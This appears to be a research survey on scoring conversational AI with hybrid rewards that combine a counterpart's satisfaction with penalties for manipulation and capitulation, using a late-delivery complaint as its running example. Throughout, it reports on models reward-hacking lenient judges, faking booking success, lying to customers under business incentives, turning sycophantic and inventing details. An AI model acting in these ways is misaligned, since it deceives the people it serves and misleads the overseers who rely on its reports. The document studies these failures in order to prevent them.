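# Hybrid Rewards That Combine a Counterpart's Outcome with Constraints on Manipulation and Capitulation

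## Why the other person's outcome is scored, and why that is not enough

A hybrid reward scores conversational AI on two kinds of criteria. The first is the outcome for the counterpart, the person on the other side of the conversation, such as whether an angry customer ended up calm or how satisfied they reported being. The second is a set of process constraints, which are rules about how the AI may bring that outcome about. The main ones forbid manipulation and capitulation. Manipulation means raising the outcome score by misleading the counterpart or bypassing their judgement. Capitulation means raising it by abandoning facts or fair judgement, or by conceding terms that the counterpart has no good claim to. Developers can use the score to train or test a dialogue system.

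Scoring the counterpart's outcome captures much of what a customer service or emotional support conversation is for, and nobody has to define a good reply in advance. But people can end a conversation content for bad reasons.

### A late delivery, handled four ways

A customer writes to a food delivery company. Dinner came more than an hour late, and the customer is furious and demands the price of the whole order back, plus credit for next time. An AI answers on the company's behalf. Suppose that under the company's terms a delay of this length entitles the customer to the delivery fee and nothing more. The AI could handle the complaint in at least four ways:

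- (A) It apologises, explains truthfully that the restaurant sent the order out late, and refunds the delivery fee.
- (B) It calms the customer by promising that a manager will phone tonight to arrange a full refund. No manager will phone.
- (C) It grants everything, the full price and the credit.
- (D) It quotes the refund clause accurately, credits the delivery fee and closes the chat, without a word about the spoiled evening.

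Most people would want A. But if the company scores each conversation only by how the customer feels at the end, B and C both score higher than A. The customer in A got less than they asked for and is probably still a little annoyed, while the customer in B expects a full refund and the customer in C already has one.

Asking the customer again the next day would only partly fix the score. It would catch the false promise, because the promised call would not have come by then, but a customer who was given money they weren't owed would still be pleased, so the giveaway would go undetected.

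Conduct rules alone fail in the opposite direction. A and D are both truthful, and both pay exactly what the company owes, so a checker that looks only for lies and unearned concessions passes both. A rule requiring an apology would nominally separate them, but the AI could satisfy it with a stock sentence, and whether the apology did any good depends on its effect on the customer. Adding more such rules may also do harm. *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's description of how it wants its AI to behave, gives the example of a model that learns always to recommend professional help when emotional topics come up, even when this does not serve the person. Anthropic worries that the model would generalise from the narrow rule to a broader trait, caring more about covering itself than about the person's needs. A model with that trait would answer a complaint with something like D.

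Some evidence from simulations suggests that the difference between A and D affects how people react. In *Reducing Conversational Escalation in Large Language Model Dialogue with Nonviolent Communication Constraints*, Sun, Xu and Li (2026) had language models play upset users and compared an ordinary AI assistant with one instructed to acknowledge feelings, avoid blame and ask before advising. In one episode, the ordinary assistant responded to a complaint by immediately listing logistical solutions, and the simulated user went on to threaten "consequences". The instructed assistant acknowledged the frustration first, and the user moved towards negotiating. This episode makes the instructions look more effective than they usually were. On average, they improved the result by only about 0.1 to 0.2 points on a scale from −2 to +2.

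The closest match to the late-delivery case in actual training comes from Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese delivery company Meituan, in *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents*. They trained models on simulated complaints about delays, damaged food and missing items, combining a satisfaction score with conduct scores and a cap on how often the model could hand out vouchers. They call a handling like C a "false success", a complaint resolved by spending too much. One of their sample dialogues shows why satisfaction alone is a poor guide. A blunt customer insisted on a full refund but refused to send a photo of the food, and the model politely held to the photo requirement. The model scored 12 out of 12 for reasoning and 26 out of 28 for communication, while the customer's satisfaction was 2 out of 5.

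They also trained a version of their smaller model on conduct scores alone. It reasoned slightly better than the full system (10.21 against 10.07 out of 12), but simulated customers were less satisfied with it (2.42 against 2.74 out of 5), and it issued vouchers in more conversations (41.2% against 30.8%). Rewarding good conduct, as these rules defined it, was therefore not enough to match the full system on satisfaction or voucher use. Because this run removed both the satisfaction score and the voucher cap, the separate effect of each is unknown.

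### Whose interests are at stake

C looks like a success only if one ignores who pays for it. The AI acts for the delivery company, its principal, while the customer is the counterpart, and the two want different things. The AI could also harm people outside the chat. For example, it could soothe the customer by blaming the courier for a delay that the restaurant caused, and a score based on the customer's mood would not measure the harm to the courier.

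Anthropic draws these lines a little differently. It counts both the business that deploys the model and the ordinary user as principals, and gives the business priority in most conflicts. The business may restrict what the AI does for users but may not turn the AI against their basic interests. When the AI negotiates for someone, the other side is not a principal. The AI should be honest and considerate towards that side without representing its interests. The delivery case falls between these two situations because the customer is both a user of the service and a claimant against the company that runs it.

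The constraints protect the customer as well as the company's money, because the principal's interest can also pull a model towards dishonesty. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tests models on cases where a company owes a customer a refund or some other remedy. A neutral question first confirms that the model knows this. The model then receives a private business reason to prefer the company's option, with no instruction to lie, and talks to a simulated customer. Averaged over eighteen models, about a quarter of these conversations contained a false claim. GPT-5.5 made none and Claude Opus 4.8 almost none, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro made one in more than half of its conversations.

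The same experiment indicates how far the counterpart's own report can be trusted. Simulated customers who started out distrustful caught 72% of the lies told by the eleven models that lied most readily, while those who started out trusting caught 32%. If asked to score their satisfaction, the trusting customers would presumably have rated many of the lies they missed as decent service. The simulated customers followed a built-in trust rule, and real people may well be better or worse at noticing lies.

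### How a model learns from conversations

This matters mainly because scores in reinforcement learning produce behaviour as well as describe it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the basic procedure. The model writes replies to a prompt, the developers rate them with one or more reward signals, and an update makes higher-rated replies more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. The model in training is called the policy, and it can be thought of as a rule that takes the conversation so far and assigns probabilities to possible next replies.

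An outcome such as "the customer ended up calm" exists only once the conversation is over, so training has to treat the whole conversation as one unit. *MIMESIS* (2026) describes a typical arrangement, in which the policy holds a group of complete conversations with the same partner for each task. Each conversation receives a reward, and the training method compares the rewards within the group. It then makes the policy more likely to produce replies from conversations that scored above the group's average and less likely to produce replies from those that scored below it.

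Gao and colleagues used groups of four conversations. Suppose one group contains the giveaway, the false promise, the cold recital and the honest handling of the late delivery, and the reward is the customer's final mood. The giveaway and the false promise score above the group's average, so both become more likely. The cold recital scores below it and becomes less likely. The honest handling scores near the average, so it becomes only slightly more likely, or may even become less likely. After many rounds the policy lies or gives in more often, although nobody asked it to and no single update was large. This happens in simulation. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports that models learned to present failed bookings as successful, and *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026)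 found that rewarding users' reactions made a model endorse people who were in the wrong.

The partner in these conversations is usually a simulated user, a language model that plays the counterpart and often reports the outcome score too. Gao and colleagues built theirs from real service logs, with profiles that set how cooperative the customer is and what they want. After each reply, the simulated customer responds and rates its satisfaction. This makes thousands of practice conversations practical, but they may be too easy. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found that AI agents completed 63.6% of customer-service tasks with human customers and up to 77.8% with simulated ones, who volunteered every relevant detail and never showed real frustration. The missing frustration matters if the agent is supposed to learn how to calm an angry person. In *Lost in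 Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) compared simulated users with participants in four countries on retail tasks, and found that simulation made agents look too good on moderately difficult tasks but too weak on hard ones.

Scoring conduct also requires a judge, a language model that reads a conversation and decides whether it meets some criterion. Gao and colleagues' training judge gave every turn 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of a list of principles, such as empathy and following business rules. Judges can miss problems. In another of the sample dialogues, a customer whose chocolate pudding arrived cold only wanted the restaurant to know, and the model promised to report it immediately. The simulation let the model either keep chatting or issue a voucher, and it kept chatting throughout, so no report was sent. The evaluating judge still gave it full marks. A real deployment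 might have a reporting channel behind the chat, which would make the promise fine. A judge working from the dialogue history cannot tell whether such a channel exists, and that is what separates A from B.

A satisfaction rating is an outcome criterion because it concerns where the counterpart ended up, while "make no false promises" is a process criterion because it concerns what the AI did. A conversation can violate the process criterion and still end happily. The literature doesn't use "process" consistently. *EIBench* (2026), on managing users' emotions, adds a "process reward" for each turn that leaves the simulated user less upset or more willing to engage. This reward still measures the outcome, only more often, so a false promise that calmed the customer would earn it. A hybrid reward needs process criteria that judge the AI's conduct. A very simple example is the reward in *Evaluating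 & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025), which combines a score for success at the task, such as the result of a negotiation, with a penalty for deception over the whole conversation.

### The same score in testing and in training

A company can use a hybrid score to compare finished systems without training anything on it. It can run each system through a set of complaints and compare the results, as Sun and colleagues did with their two assistants. If the judge misses some kinds of false promise, the comparison will be somewhat inaccurate, but the error won't change how the systems behave.

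The same blind spot does more damage in training. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as the sum of the reply's true quality, the judge's biases and random noise. Noise favours no particular kind of reply, so it largely cancels over many conversations, but bias does not. If the judge overlooks promises phrased in a certain way, conversations that contain them keep their high satisfaction scores and escape the penalty, and each update makes that phrasing more common. A loophole that affected one conversation in fifty at the start can become the policy's normal behaviour. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) similarly defines reward hacking, or gaming, as a policy learning to cater to the preferences of the judge that trains it.

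A partial remedy is to evaluate the model with different judges from the one used in training. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one judge supplies the reward, and a panel of three stronger models grades the same replies for evaluation only. A widening gap between the reward and the panel's grades reveals gaming. Because the panel applies the same list of criteria, this method catches faults in the judge but not in the criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) starts from a finding by Mahmoud and colleagues that judges using the list of criteria preferred the trained model, while judges without the list preferred the model as it was before training.

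The best-known case with real users is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o. The company already trained on several reward signals, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the influence of the main signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. The model began to validate users' doubts and fuel their anger. Most of the company's tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model before release seemed to like it. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after releasing it.

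Deciding that a reward should include both the other person's outcome and constraints on behaviour leaves two questions open. The first is how heavily to penalise a lie relative to the other person's satisfaction, and whether to use a penalty at all rather than withhold the whole reward from any conversation that contains a lie, or cap how often a behaviour may occur. The second is whether a policy can game the constraints as readily as it games the outcome. It might get past a judge that checks for false statements by misleading people with true ones, or stay under a cap on refunds by turning away customers the company owes money.

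## How the counterpart's outcome is turned into a score

To weigh a customer's satisfaction against a penalty for lying, a designer needs to express that satisfaction as a number. Researchers have derived such numbers from the counterpart's mood, satisfaction ratings, later behavior and resulting beliefs. Some argue for using how people's lives go in the longer run. The choice of measure determines which bad conversations score well before any penalty applies.

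### Mood, as a simulated person reports it

Mood is easy to score in simulation, because the model that plays the counterpart can report it after every reply. At the Chinese technology company Tencent, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RLVER*, trained a small model to comfort people using almost nothing but this number. They took their simulated people from a test that Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Sentient Agent as a Judge*, had built at the same company. A training conversation runs like this:

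1. A language model invents a persona from three character traits, three things the person might say to friends, and an age.
2. It adds a situation, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. One person only wants to vent, for instance, while another wants help thinking through a dilemma. It also writes rules for how this person reacts to different kinds of reply.
3. The model in training replies. The simulated user, played by the language model DeepSeek-V3, reasons about how the reply would make this person feel and gives a new emotion score between 0 and 100.
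4. The simulated user writes its next message in keeping with that score, and the exchange continues.
5. The conversation stops when the user's goal is met, after ten turns, or if the score falls to zero. The reward is the final score divided by 100.

Before training, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 13.3 on the Sentient Benchmark, a set of supportive conversations scored in the same way. After training, it averaged 79.2, close to the 82.4 of Gemini 2.5 Pro, then the top model on the benchmark. The share of conversations that ended with a score below 10 fell from 76% to 9%. This was the best of four main runs, and it required the model to write out its reasoning before each reply. The other three runs had averages between 61.7 and 72.0.

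The same framework supplied both the training reward and the test, with DeepSeek-V3 playing the user each time. The improvement therefore shows that the model learned to please this simulated user. How much of it would carry over to real people is unknown, but there are signs that some would not. When the researchers made the simulated user more demanding and more reserved, the trained model scored 59.6. In everyday small talk it improved from 37.8 to 62.1, well short of Gemini's 83.3.

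As training progressed, the model praised the user much more often and showed more empathy, but still rarely gave advice. Wang and colleagues interpret this as genuine empathy, which it may be, but flattery would also raise a mood score if the simulated user enjoyed it.

### What "verifiable" means when a model produces the number

RLVER stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable emotion rewards. The term "verifiable rewards" comes from training on mathematics and code, where a program can check an answer against a known solution or run the code to see if it works. No comparable check exists for an emotion score. Wang and colleagues call the score verifiable because it follows from explicit reasoning about the persona, the conversation and the user's goals. They also call it deterministic, and argue that it avoids the opacity of a learned reward model.

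A researcher can audit a suspiciously high score by reading the simulated user's thoughts to see what produced it. But a score can be consistent and still wrong. A simulated user whose mood rose ten points at every compliment would be consistent, but it would reward flattery. Likewise, a false promise that a manager will call would earn a score as "verifiable" as one for an honest reply.

The main evidence that the scores reflect something real is their correlation of 0.82 with ratings based on the Barrett-Lennard Relationship Inventory, an established questionnaire about relationships such as that between a counsellor and a client. Zhang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3, rather than a person, read the simulated user's inner thoughts and rate how well they matched twelve of the questionnaire's statements. By default, DeepSeek-V3 also played the simulated user, generating both the thoughts and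 the emotion scores. The correlation therefore mostly shows that a model's scores are consistent with its own explanations of them, which is worth checking but does not establish that a person would have felt the same.

### Satisfaction, and a questionnaire tested on people

A satisfaction rating applies to something specific, such as the service or the deal. Meituan's simulated customers gave a single rating out of 5, which does not show what they were satisfied with. Negotiation researchers had already worked on this problem with real people.

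Curhan, Elfenbein and Xu (2006), in *What do people value when they negotiate?*, developed a questionnaire called the Subjective Value Inventory in four studies. They first asked 103 students, members of the public and negotiation practitioners what they had valued in their own past negotiations. The answers fell into 20 categories, which negotiation theorists then sorted into four groups:

- feelings about the terms of the deal
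- feelings about oneself, such as whether one lost face
- feelings about the process, such as whether it was fair
- feelings about the relationship, such as trust in the other side

The third study turned these into a questionnaire and confirmed the four-part structure. The fourth compared the questionnaire with related and unrelated measures and found that it predicted whether negotiators were willing to deal with the same person again.

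With four scores, a company could learn more about the late delivery. A customer who got the honest apology might rate the terms poorly but the process and the relationship well, while one who got the cold recital would probably rate all four poorly. Even the process score is an outcome score, since a customer can feel fairly treated by someone who is lying.

There is also evidence that these feelings affect later negotiations. In *The objective value of subjective value* (Curhan, Elfenbein and Eisenkraft, 2010), people negotiated twice. Those who felt better after the first round got better individual and joint results in the second, even after controlling for their economic results in the first. Their feelings, but not their economic results, also predicted whether they wanted to negotiate with the same person again.

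However, satisfaction is a poor guide to whether someone got a good deal. As Curhan and colleagues point out, negotiators rarely learn the best terms the other side would have accepted, so they judge their success by intuition. Experiments have shown that people with higher aspirations can get better deals but be less satisfied with them. A negotiator may also be pleased with a result that they admit is unfairly generous to them. For example, the customer with the unearned full refund might well give top marks on all four parts.

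The questionnaire's validation also comes from ordinary negotiations between people. A policy trained on it for thousands of rounds might raise the answers in ways no human negotiator would think of, and the original studies could not have tested for that.

### What people do afterwards

Behaviour seems a more reliable measure than feelings because it does not depend on what people report. Hong, Blanco and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to train a model on it in *Outcome-Constrained Large Language Models for Countering Hate Speech*. They wanted the model to write counterspeech, meaning replies that challenge hateful comments, and they wanted to judge each reply by the conversation that follows. The "constraint" in the title is the desired outcome of that conversation, not a rule about the AI's conduct.

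They scored two outcomes. One was the incivility of the discussion after the reply:

S = αU − (1 − α)C

U is the sum of the square roots of each author's number of uncivil comments, and C is the same sum for civil comments. With α set to 0.8, incivility counts four times as much as civility. The square roots penalize hostility more when it spreads across authors. Four uncivil comments from one author add 2 to U, while one each from four authors add 4. The other outcome was what the hateful author did next. Returning without hate was best, staying away came second, and returning with more hate was worst.

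Posting machine-written replies in real arguments would have been difficult and arguably unethical, so the researchers predicted both outcomes for their model's replies instead of observing them. They trained classifiers on past Reddit discussions to make these predictions from the hateful comment and the reply. In earlier work, such classifiers identified which of two replies would lead to the more civil discussion only moderately well (F1 scores of 0.66 to 0.75, where 1 is perfect).

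They then compared prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on the same small model, Llama-2-7B. With a plain request for counterspeech, the classifier predicted low incivility after 23% of replies. Asking for a reply that would keep the discussion civil raised this to 54%, and generating ten such replies and keeping the one the classifier rated best raised it to 86%. Fine-tuning, or further training, on real replies that had led to civil discussions reached only 18%. Reinforcement learning, with a reward of 2, 1 or 0 for low, medium or high predicted incivility, reached 77%.

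Two people then rated 50 replies from the highest-scoring version of each method, without knowing which method had produced them. The highest-scoring fine-tuned version was trained on CONAN, an existing collection of counterspeech.

| Method | Predicted to lead to low incivility | Rated effective by people |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting, best of ten | 86% | 54% |
| Reinforcement learning | 77% | 72% |
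| Fine-tuning on CONAN | 23% | 80% |

The two rankings are exact opposites, partly because the classifier that graded the replies had also selected the prompted ones and supplied the reward for reinforcement learning, but was not used in fine-tuning on CONAN. Many of the prompted replies were also essays, letters or scripts with several speakers, which would look strange on social media. The human ratings are an imperfect measure too, because the raters were guessing at effects they could not see, and at first they agreed about effectiveness on only 64% of the replies.

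A reply that conceded half of a hateful comment's point might calm the commenter down, and the incivility score would count that as a success even if the commenter's behaviour were observed perfectly.

### Beliefs, and scoring every turn

A person can leave a conversation calm and satisfied but misled. Detecting this requires comparing what the counterpart believes at the end with what is true, as the belief misalignment measure does. A simulation can fix the truth in advance, such as a company's refund terms, but in real conversations it is often unavailable. Accuracy is also a narrow goal, because a cold recital of the facts would score as well as an honest apology.

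Other belief scores instead measure how far the counterpart has moved towards the AI's position. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) used one in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* to solve a practical problem with final scores. If a six-turn conversation gets a single score at the end, every reply in it gets the same credit, even one that nearly made the conversation fail. The policy also can't learn anything from comparing a group of conversations if they all end the same way.

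They therefore trained a persuader with a score for each turn. After every exchange, they made a temporary copy of the conversation and put three yes-or-no questions to the simulated listener. The questions were whether the persuader had understood the listener's real worry, whether the persuader was persuasive, and whether the listener now felt more open to the proposal. For each question they took the probability that the listener model gave to "yes" and subtracted the probability of "no", which gives a number between −1 and +1. The average of the three is the listener's belief score, B. The reward for turn t is half the change since the previous turn:

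r(t) = (B(t) − B(t−1)) / 2

Rewarding the change avoids crediting the persuader for a listener who was receptive from the start. The changes add up to half the difference between the final and starting beliefs, so a policy cannot earn a higher total by alienating the listener and then winning them back.

The researchers combined these turn rewards with a final reward for the listener's decision and the quality of the persuader's strategy. With the final reward alone, the best version got full acceptance in 35.8% of test conversations. Adding the turn rewards at a weight of 0.5 raised this to 52.5%, but a weight of 1 lowered it to 30.0%. At the heavier weight, listeners were just as receptive by the end but committed less often. Turn rewards alone did worst, at 19.2%.

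Liu and colleagues call these "process rewards", but like the turn-by-turn mood reward in *EIBench*, they measure the counterpart, not the AI's conduct. None of the three questions concerns whether what the listener now believes is true, so a lie would earn as much as an equally convincing truth. The questions also don't cover whether the listener felt pressured, and the researchers suggest adding one that does, to penalise manipulative pressure.

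Scoring each turn only by the counterpart's immediate reaction can also make the overall outcome worse. In *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue*, Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to find places and make bookings for users. The assistant generated several replies to each message, and a simulated user reacted to each reply with a positive, neutral or negative emotion, scored +1, 0 or −1. Replies that scored above the average of the alternatives earned a reward. Compared with a version without emotion training, the average emotion score rose from 0.327 to 0.404, but the share of completed tasks fell from 54.4% to 49.0%, and the assistant more often left out or invented details. The researchers suggest that the simulated user could stay happy even when information was missing or made up.

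Adding a reward for completing the task over the whole conversation raised completion to 58.0%, with mood at 0.352. With a different base model, the mood reward alone slightly increased completion, so it is not always harmful. In a test with paid participants, those who used the assistant trained on both rewards reported a mood of 4.22 out of 5, against 4.05 for the version without emotion training. That gap is small given that each version received fewer than a hundred ratings, and the participants had been assigned their tasks, so they lost nothing if a booking failed.

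### When the simulated partner never changes

RLVER's model and the persuader both trained against a fixed partner. *MIMESIS* trains its simulated user first, then freezes it while the agent learns. A policy trained this way may learn what works on one partner instead of what works in general.

*IB-RL* (Wang, Cai and colleagues at ByteDance, 2026) measured this with a bargaining game in which two players divide books, hats and balls. Each player has private values for the items, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. A policy trained against one fixed model reached agreement in 89.7% of games with that model and 59.6% with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it had not trained with. The size of the drop depended on the partners. The same policy reached 79.4% with another unfamiliar model, GLM-5.2, and a policy trained against DeepSeek did about as well with GLM-5.2 as with DeepSeek. Liu and colleagues'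 persuader also transferred fairly well, with acceptance rates of 75% and 45% from two unfamiliar listeners, against 52% from the one it had trained with. A policy may therefore learn its training partner's quirks, but it doesn't always, and the only way to find out is to test it with other partners.

Wang and colleagues propose training both sides at once, each with its own reward, so that the partner keeps changing. The resulting policies reached agreement with DeepSeek in 92.7% and 98.4% of games. They also tested the method on simulated sales calls, where success meant the customer agreed to be contacted on the messaging app WeChat. The method secured agreement in at least one of three calls for 89.6% of customer profiles, compared with 84.6% for the best policy trained with a fixed partner. Training with three fixed partners instead of one did not help, and the resulting policy reached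 only 64.2%.

Training the partner creates a new risk if the partner also reports the outcome. In the sales experiment, the simulated customer was rewarded for behaving realistically. When the researchers used a shared reward instead, the two models learned habits that raised the reward without real sales success. The success rate with unfamiliar customers fell to 38.0%, and the rate of unsupported claims rose from 8.5% to 23.9%. A simulated customer rewarded for being satisfied could cause the same problem, because it could learn to be satisfied with anything.

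A policy that works on more partners does not necessarily treat them better. In the smaller of the two model sizes tested, training both sides raised sales success to 53.4%, from 37.2% with the best fixed-partner policy, but the rate of unsupported claims rose from 9.7% to 28.6%.

### Longer-term well-being

All of these scores are fixed by the end of the conversation or soon after. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this is too early when people ask an AI for help with relationships, habits or hard decisions. They do not object to training on immediate approval for tasks such as coding or summarising, where a user can quickly judge the result. With personal problems, what someone wants to hear and what would help them often differ. One example is a person who keeps asking for reassurance about ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" is a fine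 answer once, but repeated for weeks it may keep the person from facing the situation, even though each reply would get a good rating.

They want AI companies to offer at least one widely accessible mode that users can choose, optimised for longer-term well-being. Companies would ask willing users days or weeks later about regret, clarity or progress towards their goals. At first, companies would use the answers only to evaluate the model, and would train on them once researchers had validated them.

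Anderson and colleagues describe three kinds of training signal. The first requires the fewest resources and scores each reply for behaviour that psychological research links to well-being, such as encouraging the user to consider another person's perspective, or offering support without endorsing the user's view. The second requires more resources and uses a model to predict the eventual outcome from a partial conversation. The third requires the most and compares whole conversations by their later results, which means waiting for those results. The first signal measures the AI's conduct, and using it means assuming that good outcomes follow, so it is closer to a process criterion than to an outcome score. Even with the delayed measures, Anderson and colleagues would set explicit limits on manipulation and unjustified agreement.

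The paper makes an argument and reports no training run, so it remains unclear whether such signals are strong enough to learn from. Someone's regret a month later depends on much besides one conversation with an AI. Anderson and colleagues accept that follow-up answers will be sparse and noisy and that collecting them threatens privacy, so they want participation to be voluntary and the data minimal. They respond to the charge of paternalism by proposing that users choose the mode, get a brief reason whenever the AI pushes back, and be able to overrule the AI. They concede that defaults and labels could still steer people towards the company's idea of a good life.

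## Detecting and penalising manipulation

To penalise manipulation, a designer has to tell a judge what to look for. Philosophers disagree about how to define manipulation, and a judge would check quite different things depending on the definition the designer chose.

### What counts as manipulation

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) gives an influential definition of manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting their vulnerabilities. An influence is covert if the person is unaware of it and could not easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting them. Persuasion, which offers reasons, and coercion, which leaves only one acceptable option, both happen openly. A manipulator can hide their influence by lying or by quietly playing on someone's emotions or biases. A judge applying this definition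 to the late delivery would ask whether the customer could tell what the AI was steering them towards and how, and whether the AI was exploiting a weakness.

The usual objection is that some manipulation is visible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure as examples. Susser and colleagues suspect that in such cases the manipulator tried to hide the tactic and failed. They add that people who recognise an influence can take it into account. That is true of some guilt trips, but others work even on people who recognise them. Suppose the AI truthfully tells every customer who wants a refund that the courier will lose a day's pay. Many customers would drop a fair claim even though nothing is hidden from them.

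A second family of definitions treats manipulation as influence that bypasses reason. If that means something like hypnosis or subliminal advertising, few everyday tactics qualify. Even lies are hard to fit under this definition, because a deceived person can still reason sensibly from a false belief. In an example from Susser and colleagues, someone who wants their partner to clean the house invents a visit from the partner's mother. The definition can also be too broad. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, mention graphic portrayals of the dangers of smoking, which may tell people nothing new but are not clearly manipulative. A sincere apology also works partly on the emotions. A judge that flagged every influence except reasons would flag the apology, and training would push the policy towards coldly reciting the refund clause.

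Other philosophers define manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion, or as trickery. *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes the trickery view as defining manipulation as an attempt to make someone violate what the manipulator takes to be the norms of belief, desire or emotion. Making a customer feel guilt that the manipulator considers undeserved would count. The paper rejects this view, and it would be hard to apply to a language model, because a transcript does not reveal how much guilt the model considers deserved.

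Instead of choosing one definition, Carroll and colleagues separate four things that a definition might include:

- **Incentive:** does the training setup reward the system for changing the person's behaviour, beliefs or feelings?
- **Intent:** does the system behave as if it were planning how its actions will affect some objective?
- **Covertness:** how far is the person unaware of the attempt to change them?
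- **Harm:** is the person worse off than they would have been without it?

A judge who reads one conversation can learn very little about the model's incentives, because they come from its training. Any reward that includes the customer's final mood creates an incentive to change that mood, whether by honest or dishonest means. Carroll and colleagues make a similar point about software that chooses maths exercises, which has an incentive to change students' beliefs and would be useless without one.

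Intent is meant to separate a systematic pattern from an accident, and the term does not imply anything about whether the system has a mind. One proposed test is to change how people respond and see whether the system adapts in a way that preserves its influence, but this takes many conversations, and researchers have not agreed on a measure. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests a legal alternative, attributing intent to an AI based on its designers' aims, the product's purpose or its foreseeable effects. That may work for deciding whether a company is liable, but it would attribute the same intent to every reply from the same product.

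Covertness is difficult to measure because most people do not understand how a language model works, so in one sense nearly everything it does is covert. Asking people whether the AI tried to influence them may prompt them to say yes. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) says covertness is a good proxy for manipulation but fails for guilt trips. Carroll and colleagues would call influence that a person notices and does not accept coercion, not manipulation. For a reward designer, the label matters less than having a rule that covers guilt trips like the one about the courier's lost pay.

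Showing that manipulation caused harm requires comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise, and judging which changes are bad. Susser and colleagues argue that the deepest harm of manipulation is the loss of autonomy. *Autonomy and online manipulation* replies that a person can be manipulated while remaining fully autonomous, so researchers have to test for a loss of autonomy rather than assume it. If that is right, detecting a manipulative sentence is not enough for a judge to conclude that it caused harm.

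### Judging the act or judging the effect

Researchers have mostly measured deception, which is narrower than manipulation. They can test whether a reply is false or deceptive, or whether the listener ends up further from the truth. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues compared these two approaches in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, using conversations between language models. In these conversations, a seller tried to get a buyer to view a house, a nutritionist advised a patient, a charity worker asked for a donation, and two players bargained over a set of items.

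For the act tests, a judge that knew the facts read each of the speaker's replies and decided whether the reply was deceptive, how deceptive it was from 1 to 5, or whether it contained false information. Such tests can miss misleading replies, as one sample conversation shows. A shopper wants a fast, light laptop with a long battery life and a touchscreen, for under $1,000. The laptop on offer is fast and cheap enough but lacks the other three features. When the shopper asks about the screen, the sales agent praises its "vibrant, responsive panel". The agent never tells a clear lie, so the count and the rating of deceptive replies both come to zero, even though the shopper leaves believing that the laptop has everything they asked for.

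Their effect test, belief misalignment, would catch this. It starts from a list of facts, each either true (1) or false (0), and uses a language model to estimate what the listener believes about each one. Let D be the number of facts the listener has wrong, and n the number of replies the speaker gives. The score is:

M = (D(end) − D(start)) / n

A positive score means that the listener ended further from the truth, and a negative score means that they ended closer to it.

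Take three claims about the late delivery: the restaurant sent the order out late (true), the company owes the customer the full price (false), and a manager will phone tonight (false). The truth is therefore (1, 0, 0). The customer starts out blaming the courier, believing that they are owed everything and expecting no call, which is (0, 1, 0). Two of these beliefs are wrong. If the AI gives three replies in each case, the four ways of handling the complaint might score as follows:

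| Handling | Customer's final beliefs | Wrong at the end | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest explanation and apology | (1, 0, 0) | 0 | (0 − 2) / 3 = −0.67 |
| False promise of a call | (0, 1, 1) | 3 | (3 − 2) / 3 = +0.33 |
| Full refund and credit | (0, 1, 0) | 2 | (2 − 2) / 3 = 0 |
| Cold recital of the clause | (0, 0, 0) | 1 | (1 − 2) / 3 = −0.33 |

The false promise correctly gets the worst score. The giveaway gets zero because the AI did not change what the customer believed, so detecting capitulation requires a separate test.

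A measure of deception must distinguish between moving the listener's beliefs towards the truth and moving them away from it. An older effect test, deceptive regret, adds up how much the beliefs move in either direction. In one sample conversation, a seller honestly corrected a buyer who had wrongly assumed that a house had a garage and a basement. The seller's regret score was 2, on a scale that usually runs from 0 to 2.5, so the honest correction looked like deception. Belief misalignment, which accounts for direction, gave the same conversation a score of −0.67.

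The researchers asked 20 people to rate how deceptive the speakers were in 60 conversations, 15 from each task, to see which test best matched human judgement. The two effect tests, belief misalignment and deceptive regret, had correlations of 0.788 and 0.738 with these ratings. The correlations were lower for the three act tests, at 0.672 for the count of deceptive replies, 0.609 for the count of false ones and 0.584 for the five-point rating. With only 60 conversations, chance could easily explain the gap between the two effect tests. There is somewhat stronger evidence that effect tests match people's judgements better than act tests do, but it concerns only deception.

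### Where a test of beliefs falls short

Belief misalignment depends on what the listener believes after a reply, so it is partly an outcome score. It doesn't penalise the AI for a lie that a sceptical customer rejects, but it does penalise an honest remark that a customer misunderstands. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge both problems but say that their simulated listener is rational and does not suffer from them. Real customers will sometimes reject lies and misunderstand honest remarks. A process constraint is supposed to apply whatever the result, so it should penalise a lie even when the customer rejects it.

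The formula divides by the number of replies, so it penalises the same false belief half as much in a conversation twice as long. It also gives a score of zero to an AI that leaves someone's existing error uncorrected, although some philosophers count that as deception. Training might still favour honesty, because an AI that corrected the error would score better, but a rule that flagged only positive scores would miss an AI that failed to correct it.

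The score also covers only the listed facts, but a statement about one fact can change beliefs about others. Abdulhai and colleagues give the example of a seller who truthfully says that a house has many bathrooms. A buyer who needs many bedrooms may infer that it has those too, and go to see an unsuitable house. If bedrooms are not on the list, the score will not count the buyer's mistake.

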